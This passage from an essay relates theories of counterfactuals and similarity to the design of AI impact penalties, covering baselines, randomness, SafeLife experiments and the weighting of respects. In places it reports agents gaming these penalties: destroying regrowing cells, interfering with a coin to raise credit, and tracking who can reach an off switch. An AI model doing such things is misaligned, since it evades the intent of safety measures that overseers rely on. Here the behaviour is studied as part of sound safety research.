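None of these papers compares the coat with an impact penalty, but the two cases differ in how precisely they fix the branching time. Pollock's problem arises because "my coat was stolen last night" doesn't give an exact time, so the similarity ordering has to supply one. With "the agent took a no-op at step 12", the designer restores the state saved just before that step and runs the program from there, and no similarity rule moves the branching point later. The problems of the coat, the finger-click and the atom therefore don't arise. Neither does Schwarz's backtracking problem, because the program never changes anything before the saved state.

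The inaction baseline's antecedent is "the agent did nothing from the start", and the stepwise baseline's is "the agent did nothing at its latest step". Each baseline branches off as late as its antecedent allows, so the difference between them doesn't correspond to the disagreement between Bennett, who branches early, and Lewis, who branches late for the same antecedent. Both baselines could therefore be consistent with the same theory of closeness, and the designer would still have to choose which problem to accept, the open door or the vase on the belt.

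Lewis's theory doesn't have the problem with delayed effects either. A possible world includes its whole future, so the closest world in which someone drops a vase from a tower already includes the vase hitting the ground. An impact penalty compares states, which cover only a moment, and rollouts add part of the future that those states leave out.

The problem of abruptness, which led Lewis to include a transition period in Analysis 1, does carry over. Hájek makes the same point about Nixon, whom we imagine approaching the button more smoothly rather than lunging for it at the last second. In Hájek's account, the history therefore branches off "shortly, but not too shortly" before the antecedent. Bennett called the stretch between the branching and the antecedent a ramp.

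A no-op on the highway starts abruptly, without Lewis's transition period. This breaks no law of the simulation, so the designer doesn't need the transition for consistency. But a driver who vanishes in the middle of a bend is very different from one who decides to stop driving. With a transition period, the car would slow down, pull over and park before the no-ops began. The coffee would then stay in its cup in the baseline, and the agent would be penalized for spilling it.

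Tomkow and Vihvelin argue in *The Temporal Asymmetry of Counterfactuals* that Lewis has no good way to say how long the transition from real history to the antecedent should be. In Lewis's match example, the transition lasts only the moment it takes the match to reach the striking surface. For "If Kennedy had run for a second term, he would have won," it must begin before the assassination, because Kennedy has to be alive to run. For "If dinosaurs ruled the earth, there would be no internet," it must begin much earlier. Requiring the transition to be long enough to remove whatever would have had to be different if the antecedent were true would make the account circular, because that requirement is itself stated with a counterfactual.

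A designer can avoid the circle by choosing a length for the transition, such as 30 seconds. That might suit a car, but a loaded ship takes far longer to stop, and an aircraft has to find a runway. Lewis could also leave open how a transition goes, and he thought there might be several ways. A program has to run a particular one, so somebody must decide whether the car pulls over or takes the next exit. These decisions require knowing what the machine is for and how to stop it safely, and impact penalties were supposed to reduce the need for that kind of knowledge about the task.

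## What should be done with chance and chaos?

Even after the designer has decided when and how the imagined history branches off, chance may affect what happens after that point. Suppose a coin landed heads today. Would it still have landed heads if the agent had done nothing? Philosophers have discussed such questions since the 1970s, and two of their best-known examples seem to need opposite answers.

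### A coin and a hat

In *Morgenbesser's Coin*, Loewenstein gives a version of Sidney Morgenbesser's example in which a machine fires a single photon towards two slits whenever someone presses a button. The photon has an even chance of entering either slit, and nothing in the past determines which. A coin lands heads if the photon enters the left slit and tails if it enters the right. Lucky bets on tails, which has no effect on the machine. Susan presses the button and the coin lands heads. Most people accept that if Lucky had bet on heads, he would have won.

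They seem to assume that the coin would still have landed heads. But the toss came after the bet, so they are carrying a later fact from the actual world into the imagined one.

In a 1976 example from Pavel Tichý, a man always wears his hat in bad weather, and in fine weather he wears it or leaves it at home at random. Today the weather is bad and he is wearing it. We have no reason to think he would have been wearing it if the weather had been fine. A fine day with the hat on matches the actual day in one more respect than a fine day with the hat off, but that match doesn't seem to make it any closer.

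Lewis mentioned both examples when he wondered whether approximate similarity should have little weight or none. Schaffer (2004), in *Counterfactuals, causal independence and conceptual circularity*, points out that giving it a little weight doesn't settle even the case of the coin. If Lucky bets on heads and the coin lands heads, the toss matches the actual world, but if it lands tails, the result of the bet matches, because Lucky actually lost. Either match could have wider consequences, depending on how we fill in the story.

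Schaffer solves this problem, and that of Elga's egg, by counting a match only if it is causally independent of whether the antecedent is true. The coin still lands heads because the toss doesn't depend on the bet, but whether Lucky loses does depend on it, so his losing doesn't count as a match. The rule also works for the hat. The man is wearing it because of the bad weather, so we can't assume he would have worn it on a fine day.

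The rule also handles a case that Lewis's account of quasi-miracles gets wrong. Lucky bets that Fred won't toss a million tails in a row, but Fred does. If Lucky had bet the other way, he would surely have won. Lewis has to say that Lucky would have lost, because a million tails in a row is too remarkable to happen in the closest world, even though it happened in the actual one.

### Would the coin have landed the same way?

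Loewenstein doubts the usual verdict on Morgenbesser's coin. Arif Ahmed defends it by arguing that Lucky's bet made no difference to the toss, so the toss would have come out the same whatever he had bet. But we usually assess a counterfactual by going back to just before the antecedent, making the smallest change needed, and letting events run on. Here, the photon reaches the slits again, and neither the past nor the laws determine which one it enters. It might enter the right slit even though the bet has no influence on it, so Lucky only *might* have won.

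Loewenstein suggests that people get this wrong because they rarely deal with real randomness. Suppose a basketball shot had a 99.9 per cent chance of going in, and it went in. If some irrelevant detail had been different, it would almost certainly still have gone in. Holding unaffected events fixed works well for cases like this, but it may mislead us about the photon.

Loewenstein's main argument uses another counterfactual, that if Lucky had pressed the button instead of Susan, the coin would have landed heads. This seems false, because a different press gives the photon another chance to go either way. But who presses the button doesn't affect which slit the photon enters. The press causes the coin to land, but nothing causes it to land heads *rather than tails*. Schaffer's rule therefore seems to hold the heads outcome fixed and make this counterfactual true.

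Bennett's version of the rule avoids this by holding a result fixed only if it comes from the same causal chain as in the actual world. A different bet would leave Susan's press in place, but a press by Lucky would start a new chain. Loewenstein calls this restriction ad hoc, because the chain explains why the coin landed but not why it landed heads.

Bennett's rule matches most people's answers in both cases, and Loewenstein offers the argument only as a reason for doubt. If the doubt is justified, the coin and hat cases no longer conflict, and Lewis could give approximate similarity no weight. But then nobody who turned down a bet on a truly random event could correctly say afterwards, "I would have won."

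### One coin and three penalties

Neither Schaffer nor Loewenstein discusses impact penalties, but anyone who computes a do-nothing baseline has to decide what to do with random events. Take a fair coin that shows 0 or 1. There are at least three ways to compare the actual coin with the baseline:

- With *separate draws*, the program tosses the coin again for the baseline and takes the difference between the two results.
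- With *shared noise*, it also takes the difference between two results, but it uses the same random input for both.
- With a *comparison of distributions*, it works out the probability of each result with and without the agent's action, and takes the largest difference between the probabilities.

If the agent leaves the coin alone, separate draws produce 0 and 0, 0 and 1, 1 and 0, or 1 and 1 with equal probability. The results differ in two of the four cases, so the expected difference is 1/2. The table gives the expected penalty for three things the agent might do.

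| What the agent does | Separate draws | Shared noise | Comparison of distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the coin alone | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Reverses every toss | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Makes the coin show 0 every time | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

With a fair coin, separate draws give the same expected penalty whatever the agent does, but with a biased coin the penalty can be lower when the agent interferes. Suppose the coin shows 1 30 per cent of the time. If the agent leaves it alone, two separate tosses differ with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If the agent makes the coin show 0 every time, the outcomes differ only when the baseline coin shows 1, so the expected penalty falls to 0.30.

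Shared noise carries the coin's result over, as most people do with Morgenbesser's coin. It also follows Pearl's procedure, which keeps the background conditions fixed. But the answer can depend on how the program is written. A simulator usually takes its random numbers from a sequence determined by a starting number called the *seed*. If the program uses the next number in the sequence no matter who presses the button, the coin lands heads for Lucky as well as for Susan, a result Loewenstein thinks we should reject. If one of the agent's actions uses up an extra number, every later event gets a different number, and a coin the agent never touched may land differently.

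Comparing distributions gives no penalty for reversing every toss of a fair coin. Whether this is a fault depends on when we calculate the probabilities. Before the toss, a coin that someone will reverse is still fair, so nobody who has bet on it has a worse chance of winning. After the coin has landed on 1, doing nothing would certainly leave it at 1 and reversing it would certainly make it 0, so the difference between the distributions is 1.

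Recording more about the world can also expose the reversal. Suppose the program records which slit the photon enters as well as how the coin lands. The probability of "left and heads" is 1/2 without the agent and 0 when the agent reverses every toss, so the penalty is 1/2.

### Which treatment do the published methods use?

In their experiments on relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues used a method that assumes a deterministic environment to learn which states were reachable. All three treatments give the same result in such an environment because it has no randomness.

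Their later approach gives the agent credit for a possible future task only if both the agent and an imagined agent that had followed the baseline could complete it. The algorithm draws the two agents' next states independently. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in deterministic environments the approach gives the agent no reason to interfere.

The guarantee can fail when there is randomness. Suppose two future tasks are equally likely, to have a coin showing heads and to have it showing tails, and nobody can turn the coin over once it has landed. If the agent leaves the coin alone, the chance that both its own coin and the imagined agent's coin show the required side is 1/4. If it catches the coin in the air, it can later put the coin down either way, so only the imagined agent's coin has to be right, and the chance is 1/2. Ignoring discounting, the agent doubles its expected credit by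 catching the coin. If the same noise affected both agents' coins, the chance would be 1/2 whether or not the agent caught its coin. In an appendix, Krakovna and colleagues favour using the same random seed for both agents, but they doubt this is practical outside a simulator.

The penalty in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner et al., 2019) compares the expected rewards the agent could attain after an action with those it could attain after a no-op. Each expectation averages over chance before the subtraction, so a coin toss that the agent leaves alone contributes the same amount to both and adds nothing to the penalty.

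Comparing averages can miss changes that comparing distributions would detect. If an agent replaces a coin toss for £1 with a guaranteed 50p, the expected amount of money stays the same. The penalty would detect the swap only if one of the auxiliary rewards depended on something else, such as having exactly £1.

Armstrong and Levinstein's coarse-grained penalty compares distributions. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues recommended research on this approach and knew of no concrete penalty that used it. The 2026 proposal about which actions an insurer should charge for also compares probabilities.

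### Patterns that grow back

*SafeLife 1.0* also compares distributions, but only to test agents, not to train them. Some levels of the game contain *spawners*, which create living cells at random. The yellow patterns around a spawner grow back if the agent disturbs them, while the green patterns elsewhere may be lost for good. A useful score therefore has to ignore the constant changes in the yellow cells.

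To get such a score, Wainwright and Eckersley let the game run for another 1,000 steps after the agent finishes, and record how often each square contains a living cell of each colour. They do the same for a game in which the agent never acted. This method assumes that successive states of a single game are a fair sample of the states it could have been in.

They then measure the Wasserstein distance between the two maps. Moving a cell one square adds about 0.2 to the score, moving it five squares adds about 0.76, and creating a new cell adds 1. The score isn't exactly zero even if the agent leaves the random cells alone, because each map comes from a limited sample. With 1,000 states, the error is about 10 per cent of the average number of random cells. The error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it would take 4,000 states.

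The training penalty was much simpler. The agent lost λ points whenever a cell changed from its starting state, and got them back if it restored the cell. The table shows results for agents that had to remove red cells in levels with spawners. Task and side-effect scores are fractions of the highest possible value, and each run could last about 1,000 steps.

| Penalty per cell, λ | Task completed | Average steps | Side effects on green cells | Side effects on yellow cells |
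|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 131 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 988 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 998 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 1,001 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Sampling error alone would produce a score of about 0.1 for the yellow cells. With no penalty, the agents hardly affected these cells. With a penalty of 0.5 per cell, they stayed in the level for almost the whole run and destroyed newly generated patterns to bring the board closer to its starting state. With a penalty of 1.5, they did almost nothing. The effect was much weaker when the task was to build patterns. Side effects on yellow cells then stayed near 0.1 until the penalty reached 1.5, when they rose to 0.27.

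This is the same kind of interference as taking the sushi off the belt, and it comes from using the starting state as the baseline. A do-nothing baseline with separate draws might not have stopped it, because if each square in a region is alive less than half the time, the agent can lower the expected number of mismatches by killing everything in the region, just as it could lower its penalty by making the biased coin show 0.

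### Breakfast on election day

Small actions can have unpredictable effects even without anything like a spawner. In a *chaotic* system, such as the weather, tiny differences grow until they affect the whole system. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. Partly because the voter has apricots instead of biscuits, they vote for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins.

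Armstrong and Levinstein don't think this should count as a high impact, because all sorts of minor events could have swung such a close election. Comparing distributions of outcomes gives the same result, as long as the AI can't predict the effect. If Alice has a 50 per cent chance of winning whether the AI is on or off, her victory adds nothing to the penalty.

Shared noise doesn't help here, because making breakfast disturbs the air and delays people by a few seconds, and these differences grow even if both histories begin with the same random inputs. Eventually the two histories may be no more alike than if the program had drawn them separately. The expected difference for a fair coin tossed long afterwards would then rise from 0 back to 1/2.

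Schaffer's rule has a similar problem, because few later events in a chaotic world are completely independent of the antecedent. Schaffer concedes in a footnote that a bet on an ordinary coin affects the toss slightly, through light and sound. He adds that people who become aware of this tend to change their minds about whether the bet would have won.

Determinism doesn't remove the difficulty either. *SafeLife 1.0* points out that a chaotic but deterministic environment has a single do-nothing outcome only if we specify the starting state with unlimited precision. Dorothy Edgington, whom Hájek quotes, similarly says that even under deterministic laws, "you tossed the coin" doesn't determine how it lands unless we also describe exactly how you tossed it.

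Lindner and colleagues argue that in such environments an impact penalty leaves an agent either idle or poorly regulated. Suppose a robot can earn 10 points for a task, and any movement will change 100 features of next month's weather. Walking through a vase would save time worth 1 point and change one more feature. With a penalty of β points per changed feature, the robot does the task only if β is below about 0.1, because at higher weights the penalty for changing the weather exceeds the reward for the task. But it walks round the vase only if β is above 1, so no weight both gets the task done and protects the vase.

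The problem is less serious if only unusual actions have such sensitive effects. Lindner and colleagues give the example of firing a weapon, which most agents can avoid without giving up their normal work. Describing the world in less detail helps a little, but a coarse description may still include the weather, and an advanced AI might change how it describes the world.

The problem gets worse as an AI gets better at prediction. Armstrong and Levinstein see some benefit in an AI's ignorance, because effects it can't predict hardly change its probabilities, while effects it brings about deliberately do change them. An AI that could foresee that eating apricots for breakfast would get Alice elected would have to count that breakfast as a large impact. That seems right, since the AI could then choose the winner. But an AI that could predict the distant effects of everything it did would find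 a large impact in nearly every action. Lindner and colleagues don't want to limit an agent's foresight, because the agent also needs it to avoid doing damage. They conclude that the deviation measure has to distinguish an ordinary change in the weather from a hurricane.

There is some evidence that a deviation measure can cope with randomness. Attainable utility preservation reduced side effects even in SafeLife levels where new cells appeared at random, probably because those cells had little effect on what the agent could achieve. However, these boards have only a few hundred squares, so they are a much easier test than a chaotic system like the weather.

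Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill independently reached a similar result in ethics, in *The Paralysis Argument* (2021). Many people think it is worse to cause harm than to fail to prevent it. But even driving to the shops changes the traffic, and so can change when couples conceive and which children are born. Over the centuries, the trip will lead to many harms that would not otherwise have happened and prevent many others. If the harms we cause count for more than those we prevent, the trip seems wrong, as does almost everything else we could do, so we should do as little as possible.

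An impact penalty that counts only losses has the same structure, because random losses add to it and equally likely gains don't cancel them. Comparing probabilities would remove most of this penalty, since the trip doesn't make any particular harm noticeably more likely. This solution is less clearly available to a moral theory, because we can be almost certain that the trip will lead to someone being harmed, even if we can't say whom.

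### Conditional chance instead of closeness

Comparing probabilities avoids having to choose a single alternative history. Hájek thinks that the theory of counterfactuals should also give up looking for the closest worlds. On his account, "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true exactly when

ch_t(C given A) = 1,

where ch_t is the objective chance at a time t that is shortly, but not too shortly, before A.

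He thinks of a typical counterfactual as a prediction from an imagined starting point. Nobody thinks a prediction about tomorrow is true because it describes the future that most resembles the present, so he sees no reason for similarity to matter when the prediction starts from a supposition.

In his example, someone arrives one minute early after a long journey. Getting lost very briefly would be the smallest departure from what happened, so everyday similarity implies that if they had got lost, they would have arrived on time. But if one turning was easy to miss, and missing it would have caused a long delay, then the most probable way of getting lost would have made them late.

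On Hájek's definition, the counterfactuals about Morgenbesser's coin and Tichý's hat are both false. Just before the bet, the chance that Lucky wins, given that he bets on heads, is 1/2, so it is false that he would have won if he had bet on heads. Whether the man wears his hat in fine weather is also a matter of chance, so it is false that he would have been wearing it if the weather had been fine. Hájek also allows counterfactuals that include a probability, so we can still say that if Lucky had bet on heads, it is 50 per cent probable that he would have won.

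A chance of exactly 1 is a very strict requirement. If you had let go of a cup, there would have been a tiny chance that an updraft held it up or someone caught it, so on Hájek's account it is false that the cup would have fallen. He accepts that most everyday counterfactuals are false, but says that many are approximately true, just as it is approximately true that France is hexagonal.

Hannes Leitgeb avoids this result by requiring only that the chance be very high. But then counterfactuals that are true separately can be false together. Suppose the threshold is 99 per cent and a lottery has 1,000 tickets, exactly one of which would have won if the draw had taken place. Each ticket had a 99.9 per cent chance of losing, so it is true of each one that it would have lost. Together these statements imply that no ticket would have won, which contradicts the assumption that one would have. Hájek's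 threshold of 1 avoids the contradiction.

Pitcovski and Peet (2022), in *Counterfactuals, indeterminacy, and value*, raise a different difficulty for theories that ignore unlikely outcomes. Their topic is whether an event harms someone, but the difficulty arises because the actual world may itself be unlikely. Comparing an unusual actual outcome with only the usual alternatives gives odd results.

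The same can happen with a penalty. Suppose a coin shows 1 only once in a hundred tosses, and the designer uses the usual result, 0, as the baseline. When the coin shows 1, an agent that never touched it receives a penalty of 1. The designer can avoid this by using probabilities for both the action and the baseline.

We can restate Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty in Hájek's terms, although neither paper mentions the connection. The penalty compares two of Hájek's counterfactuals with probabilities in them, one about what would happen if the AI were on and the other if it were off, and needs no ranking of worlds.

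The two kinds of probability differ slightly. Hájek uses objective chances just before the time of the antecedent, while Armstrong and Levinstein use a probability distribution that the AI has to estimate. The timing matters in the financial crash example, where the AI being off was evidence that a crash had made the company cancel the project. Just before the owners would turn the AI on, the crash has either happened or not, so its chance is 0 or 1, and it is the same whether we suppose that the AI is on or off. Using Hájek's chances therefore avoids the problem without a noisy wire.

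Conditional chances can therefore replace closeness in working out what would have happened, but they don't measure how different two outcomes are. Armstrong and Levinstein's formula gives the same penalty whether a 3 per cent chance of sunshine becomes a 3 per cent chance of cloud or a 3 per cent chance of a hurricane. The distance in SafeLife distinguishes small changes from large ones, but only because Wainwright and Eckersley first decided how much moving a cell from one square to another should add to it.

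## Can many respects of similarity be combined into one?

Creating one cell adds as much to the SafeLife score as moving five cells one square each. Any deviation measure that covers more than one kind of change needs relative weights like these. A similarity ordering of worlds may need them too, since one world can match ours better in its laws and another in its particular facts.

### Counting shared properties

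The philosopher Nelson Goodman doubted that similarity means anything unless someone specifies the respects in which things are compared. In a 1972 essay, later published in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020), he considered counting the properties that two things share. He treated properties as classes of things and found that every pair shares the same number of them.

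Suppose there are only three possible outcomes: a whole vase, a broken vase and a house burned to the ground. The whole vase and the broken vase share two classes, the class of just those two and the class of all three. The whole vase and the burned house also share two classes, the class of just that pair and the class of all three. By this count, breaking the vase is as big a change as burning down the house. The same holds for n outcomes, since any two of them share 2^(n−2) classes.

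Satosi Watanabe had proved the same result in 1969. He called it the *ugly duckling theorem*, because by this count a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. *Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe 1986) treats the theorem and Goodman's invented colour "grue" as examples of a relativity that comes from logic and language. "Grue" applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to all other things if they are blue.

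The theorem no longer applies if some classes count for more than others. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (2025) weights each class by the length of a computer program that generates it, so simpler classes count for more. This avoids choosing properties by hand, but a simple property may not be an important one. A program that adds up the mass of the objects in a room is much easier to write than one that can tell whether a person on the floor is asleep or dead.

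Goodman also considered weighting properties by importance, but objected that importance changes with context. At an airport check-in desk, an onlooker may notice the shape and colour of the bags, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers care about where the bags are going. He accepted that similarity is definite enough within a given context, but argued that once we have said which property matters, we can say that both things have it, and the word "similar" adds nothing.

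In Turner and colleagues' experiments, random auxiliary rewards kept the box out of the corner even though they don't single out any property as important. The room with three vases helps to explain why. It has eight states, which form 256 different sets. Suppose each set has a reward that the agent earns by reaching any state in the set. If we measure the distance between two states by counting the sets that contain exactly one of them, any two different states are 128 apart. Attainable utility depends instead on which states the agent can still reach. From the baseline, it can reach all eight and earn every reward except the one for the empty set. The agent loses access to 15 of those rewards if it breaks one vase, 63 if it breaks two, and 127 if it breaks all three. The rewards have equal weight, but the distances differ because the agent can break vases and can't mend them.

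### Arrow's theorem

Lewis needs only an ordering of worlds, so perhaps he can avoid rates of exchange by ranking worlds in each respect separately and then combining the rankings. Voting systems face the same problem when they combine the preferences of many people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) introduces it with three voters whose preferences produce a cycle. Here is the same pattern with three worlds and three respects of similarity:

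| Respect | Closest to our world | Second | Furthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws of nature | X | Y | Z |
| Past events | Y | Z | X |
| Later events | Z | X | Y |

Suppose we compare worlds X, Y and Z by their laws, past events and later events, and count one world as closer than another overall if it is closer in at least two of these three respects. Suppose also that X is closer than Y in laws and later events, Y is closer than Z in laws and past events, and Z is closer than X in past and later events. Then X is closer overall than Y, Y is closer than Z, and Z is closer than X, so none of the three is the closest.

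The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that majority voting is not the only method with a serious fault. Morreau (2010), in *It Simply Does Not Add Up*, and Kroedel and Huber (2013), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Arrow*, independently applied his theorem to similarity. Kroedel and Huber set out four conditions that a method of combining respects should meet:

- If X is closer than Y in every respect, then X is closer overall. We can call this unanimity.
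- Which of X and Y is closer overall depends only on how each respect ranks those two, and not on where any other world comes. This is independence.
- The method works for every possible combination of rankings.
- There is no "dictator", meaning a respect that always prevails, so that a world closer in that respect is closer overall whatever the other respects are like.

The result must also be an ordering, which rules out cycles. By Arrow's theorem, no method can satisfy all these requirements if there are at least three worlds.

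The proof shows that any method meeting the first three conditions has a dictator. It starts with a world X that is last in every respect and therefore, by unanimity, last overall. X is then moved from last place to first in one respect at a time. Once X is first in every respect, it is also first overall.

X can't be in the middle of the overall ranking at any stage. Suppose Y were closer overall than X, and X closer than Z. Since X is either first or last in each respect, we could move Z ahead of Y in every respect without changing how X compares with either. By independence, Y would still be closer overall than X, and X closer than Z, so Y would be closer than Z. But by unanimity Z would be closer than Y, which is a contradiction. X must therefore jump from last place to first overall when it moves up in one particular respect.

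That respect is the dictator. Suppose Y and Z are any two other worlds, Y is closer than Z in this respect, and the other respects rank them in any way. We put X between Y and Z in the dictator's ranking, first in the respects where it moved up earlier, and last in the rest. In every respect, X then compares with Z as it did just after the jump, so X is closer than Z overall. In every respect, X compares with Y as it did just before the jump, so Y is closer than X overall. Y is therefore closer than Z overall, and by independence this would be true wherever we had put X. A similar argument covers pairs that include X.

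### Is a dictator so bad?

Lewis's four priorities rank respects of similarity instead of adding them up, so they seem to make the avoidance of big miracles a dictator, a respect that always prevails over the others. Morreau argues that dictators give wrong results, using a variation on one of Lewis's examples. It seems true that Caesar would have dropped the atom bomb if he had commanded troops in Korea, provided we imagine him with a modern commander's knowledge of weapons. If similarity in knowledge of weapons always prevails, no world can be closer than one where Caesar's knowledge is completely modern. There, he has never heard of weapons that people forgot thousands of years ago, so it can't be true that he would have used those too. But someone could reasonably think he would have used both the bomb and the forgotten weapons.

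Kroedel and Huber point out that Lewis may not have meant his priorities so strictly. He wrote elsewhere only that there "might" be priorities rather than trade-offs, and he proposed these four for deterministic worlds and ordinary contexts. It is unclear whether they work for counterfactuals like the one about tailless kangaroos. If some contexts have no dictator and meet the theorem's other conditions, the respects of similarity cannot be combined into one overall ordering there.

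The condition that the method must work for every combination of rankings can also be questioned. Unlike a voter, who can change their mind, a given world can't become more or less like ours in its laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Susan Hurley made a similar objection to applying Arrow's theorem to moral values. But Morreau's version of the theorem allows for different sets of things to compare, so the different combinations can come from different candidates without any candidate changing.

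Some combinations may still be impossible because one respect depends on another. For example, if the laws of nature depend on particular facts, two worlds with the same particular facts must have the same laws. Kroedel and Huber reply that the theorem needs only one context in which the relevant respects are independent of each other, and they describe one.

### Books and articles

In their example, a university department is hiring a researcher based only on publications, and Alice gets the job. The table lists the three candidates' publications in two versions of the story.

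| Candidate | Books | Articles in the first version | Articles in the second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 40 | 2 |
| Brenda | 0 | 40 | 2 |
| Charlotte | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If Alice had turned the job down, Brenda would have got it in the first version and Charlotte in the second. Yet in both versions, Charlotte is more like Alice in books and Brenda is more like her in articles. Since the rankings are the same, a method that uses only rankings and satisfies independence has to choose the same person both times.

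Kroedel and Huber therefore use *ranking functions*, which, despite their name, carry more information than an order. In each respect, a world gets a whole number that says how far it is from ours, starting from 0. Its overall rank is

r(w) = m_1 · r_1(w) + … + m_n · r_n(w) − MIN,

where r_1 to r_n are its ranks in the different respects, m_1 to m_n are their weights, and MIN is a constant that makes the lowest overall rank 0. If an article has a weight of 1 and a book has any weight from 3 to 39, the formula gives the right answer in both versions. The sum meets numerical counterparts of all four conditions, and Lewis can still read an ordering of worlds off the result.

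Measuring each respect with numbers is not enough to avoid the problem. Morreau shows that the theorem also holds for respects measured on an *interval scale*, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, where the zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary. We can turn any two different numbers into any other two in the same order by changing the zero and the unit. If we may look at only two worlds at a time, we then learn no more from a difference of 40 articles than from a difference of 2. The economist Amartya Sen found that knowing how strongly each voter prefers something likewise doesn't avoid the problem unless we can also compare the strengths of different voters' preferences.

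Kroedel and Huber's solution therefore requires a rate of exchange between books and articles. Morreau doubts that such rates usually exist for similarity. Suppose someone who resembles you puts on a little weight. How much closer to your temperature would they have to be to make up for it? Morreau can't believe there is a factual answer, even a rough one. If there were, we should at least be able to say whether it would take "only a little" or "quite a lot".

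Kroedel and Huber think the answer is merely vague, just as it is vague how many hairs a person can have and still be bald. Suppose Jones is heavier and much hotter than you. They find it natural to say that, to stay as similar to you, he would have to cool down only a little if he gained one kilogram, and vastly more if he gained a hundred. This seems weak evidence, because a bigger gain would need more cooling at any fixed rate between degrees and kilograms. But they also say that one degree of cooling clearly wouldn't make up for a hundred kilograms. If that is right, some rates are clearly wrong, and the acceptable ones have at least a rough limit.

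Morreau allows that people can sometimes just decide on a rate. His example is the car that James Dean crashed. If someone builds a car from some of its parts, enthusiasts and their lawyers can decide how many original parts the new car needs to count as the same car. But deciding that a match would have lit if struck cannot make it true.

### The units of a penalty

Arrow's theorem doesn't directly rule out an impact penalty that adds up numerical differences, because the penalty uses magnitudes and treats a point of one auxiliary reward as equal to a point of another. The designer can also choose the exchange rate between rewards, much like the car enthusiasts, but the choice can change which outcome the agent prefers.

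Suppose outcome P differs from the baseline by 1 point on one auxiliary reward and 4 on another, while outcome Q differs by 3 on the first and 1 on the second. Now suppose we triple the scale of the first reward.

| Outcome | Total difference | Total after tripling the first reward |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 + 4 = 5 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| Q | 3 + 1 = 4 | 9 + 1 = 10 |

Q was closer to the baseline, but multiplying the first reward by more than 1.5 makes P closer without changing the outcomes themselves.

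In attainable utility preservation, as Lindner and colleagues describe it, each of the X auxiliary rewards has a weight of 1/X. These equal weights don't correct for differences in the rewards' scales. Lindner and colleagues note that the penalty's overall weight may have to convert the penalty into the same units as the task reward, but this weight can't correct for those differences either, because it multiplies the totals for P and Q by the same number. The scaling term in Turner and colleagues' formula divides both totals by the same number, so it doesn't affect their order.

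A designer could instead divide each difference by that reward's value after a no-op. If these values are 10 and 20, the total is 1/10 + 4/20 = 0.30 for P and 3/10 + 1/20 = 0.35 for Q. Tripling the first reward, which only changes its arbitrary unit, no longer affects the totals, but adding a constant to it does. If every outcome is worth 10 more points on the first reward, its value after a no-op rises to 20, and the totals become 0.25 for P and 0.20 for Q, which reverses their order. The designer would therefore have to justify where each reward's zero is set.

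Another option is to give all the rewards the same range. Turner and colleagues drew their random rewards from between 0 and 1, so no reward was given a larger scale than the others. Relative reachability also uses numbers between 0 and 1, and counts every state equally. However, the designer still decides which differences make two states distinct, and this can implicitly give some differences more weight than others.

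Suppose an agent can break a vase and stain a white wall, and can undo neither. If the designer records the wall only as clean or stained, there are four states. Breaking the vase and staining the wall each make two of them unreachable, so without discounting the penalty for either is 0.5. If the designer instead records ten colours of stain, and the agent can change one colour to another, there are 22 states. Breaking the vase makes 11 of them unreachable, so its penalty is still 0.5, but staining the wall makes only 2 unreachable, so its penalty falls to about 0.09.

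Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli avoided the problem in their main SafeLife experiments by using only one auxiliary reward. That reward is a dictator in Arrow's sense, but this is harmless in a game where the same kinds of damage hinder most goals.

Designers could also replace points with grades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that voters can escape Arrow's theorem by grading candidates on a common scale, such as "good", "acceptable" and "poor", and electing the one with the highest median grade. The median would be a poor choice for a penalty, because an agent that caused a disaster in one respect and no harm in the others would still get a good grade. Using the worst grade would prevent this. But each grade has to mean the same thing for all the respects, so somebody must decide how much spilled paint is as "severe" as a broken vase.

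### Can a measure of impact be value-free?

Before designers can weigh respects of similarity, they must choose which ones to include, and Lindner and colleagues argue that this choice requires a view about what is good or bad. Physically, a hurricane and a harmless change in the weather are both changes in the motion of the air. If the penalty simply grew with the size of the change, it would be large for many hurricanes, but also for a huge, harmless shift in the winds over an empty ocean.

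Their main example is an AI that runs a chemical plant. It is rewarded for production and penalized for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose one reaction produces 5 tonnes of toxic waste, another produces 20 tonnes of oxygen, and both yield the same amount of product. If the weight on the penalty is low enough for the AI to run the plant, it will choose the toxic reaction. A higher weight only shuts the plant down. The designer could use auxiliary rewards that reflect how bad each kind of waste is, but would then have to specify values for a great many possible effects, which impact penalties were meant to make unnecessary.

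Turner's online post *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* suggests a different way to tell the hurricane from the harmless weather. He thinks researchers, including himself, went wrong by asking how different two states of the world are. He proposes instead that people feel something has had an impact on them because it changes how well they can achieve what they want. Losing your keys, failing an important exam or losing your sight may change very little in the world as a whole, but each can greatly change what you can do. A hurricane has a large impact because it greatly changes what many people can do.

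One commenter gives an opposite example, in which a large physical change has almost no impact. If a pile of money is on the Moon, you can't get it, and that doesn't change if someone moves it trillions of miles further away to Alpha Centauri.

Another commenter objects that differences between states are an adequate measure of impact if the states are described using the agent's own model of the world. On this view, a useful agent already ignores the air molecules it pushes aside. If people matter to its plans, perhaps because they could stop it, its model will include them in detail, and the measure will be sensible without further work. But an agent would represent people in the ways that matter to *its* goal. It might track who can reach the off switch and record nothing about whether they are in pain.

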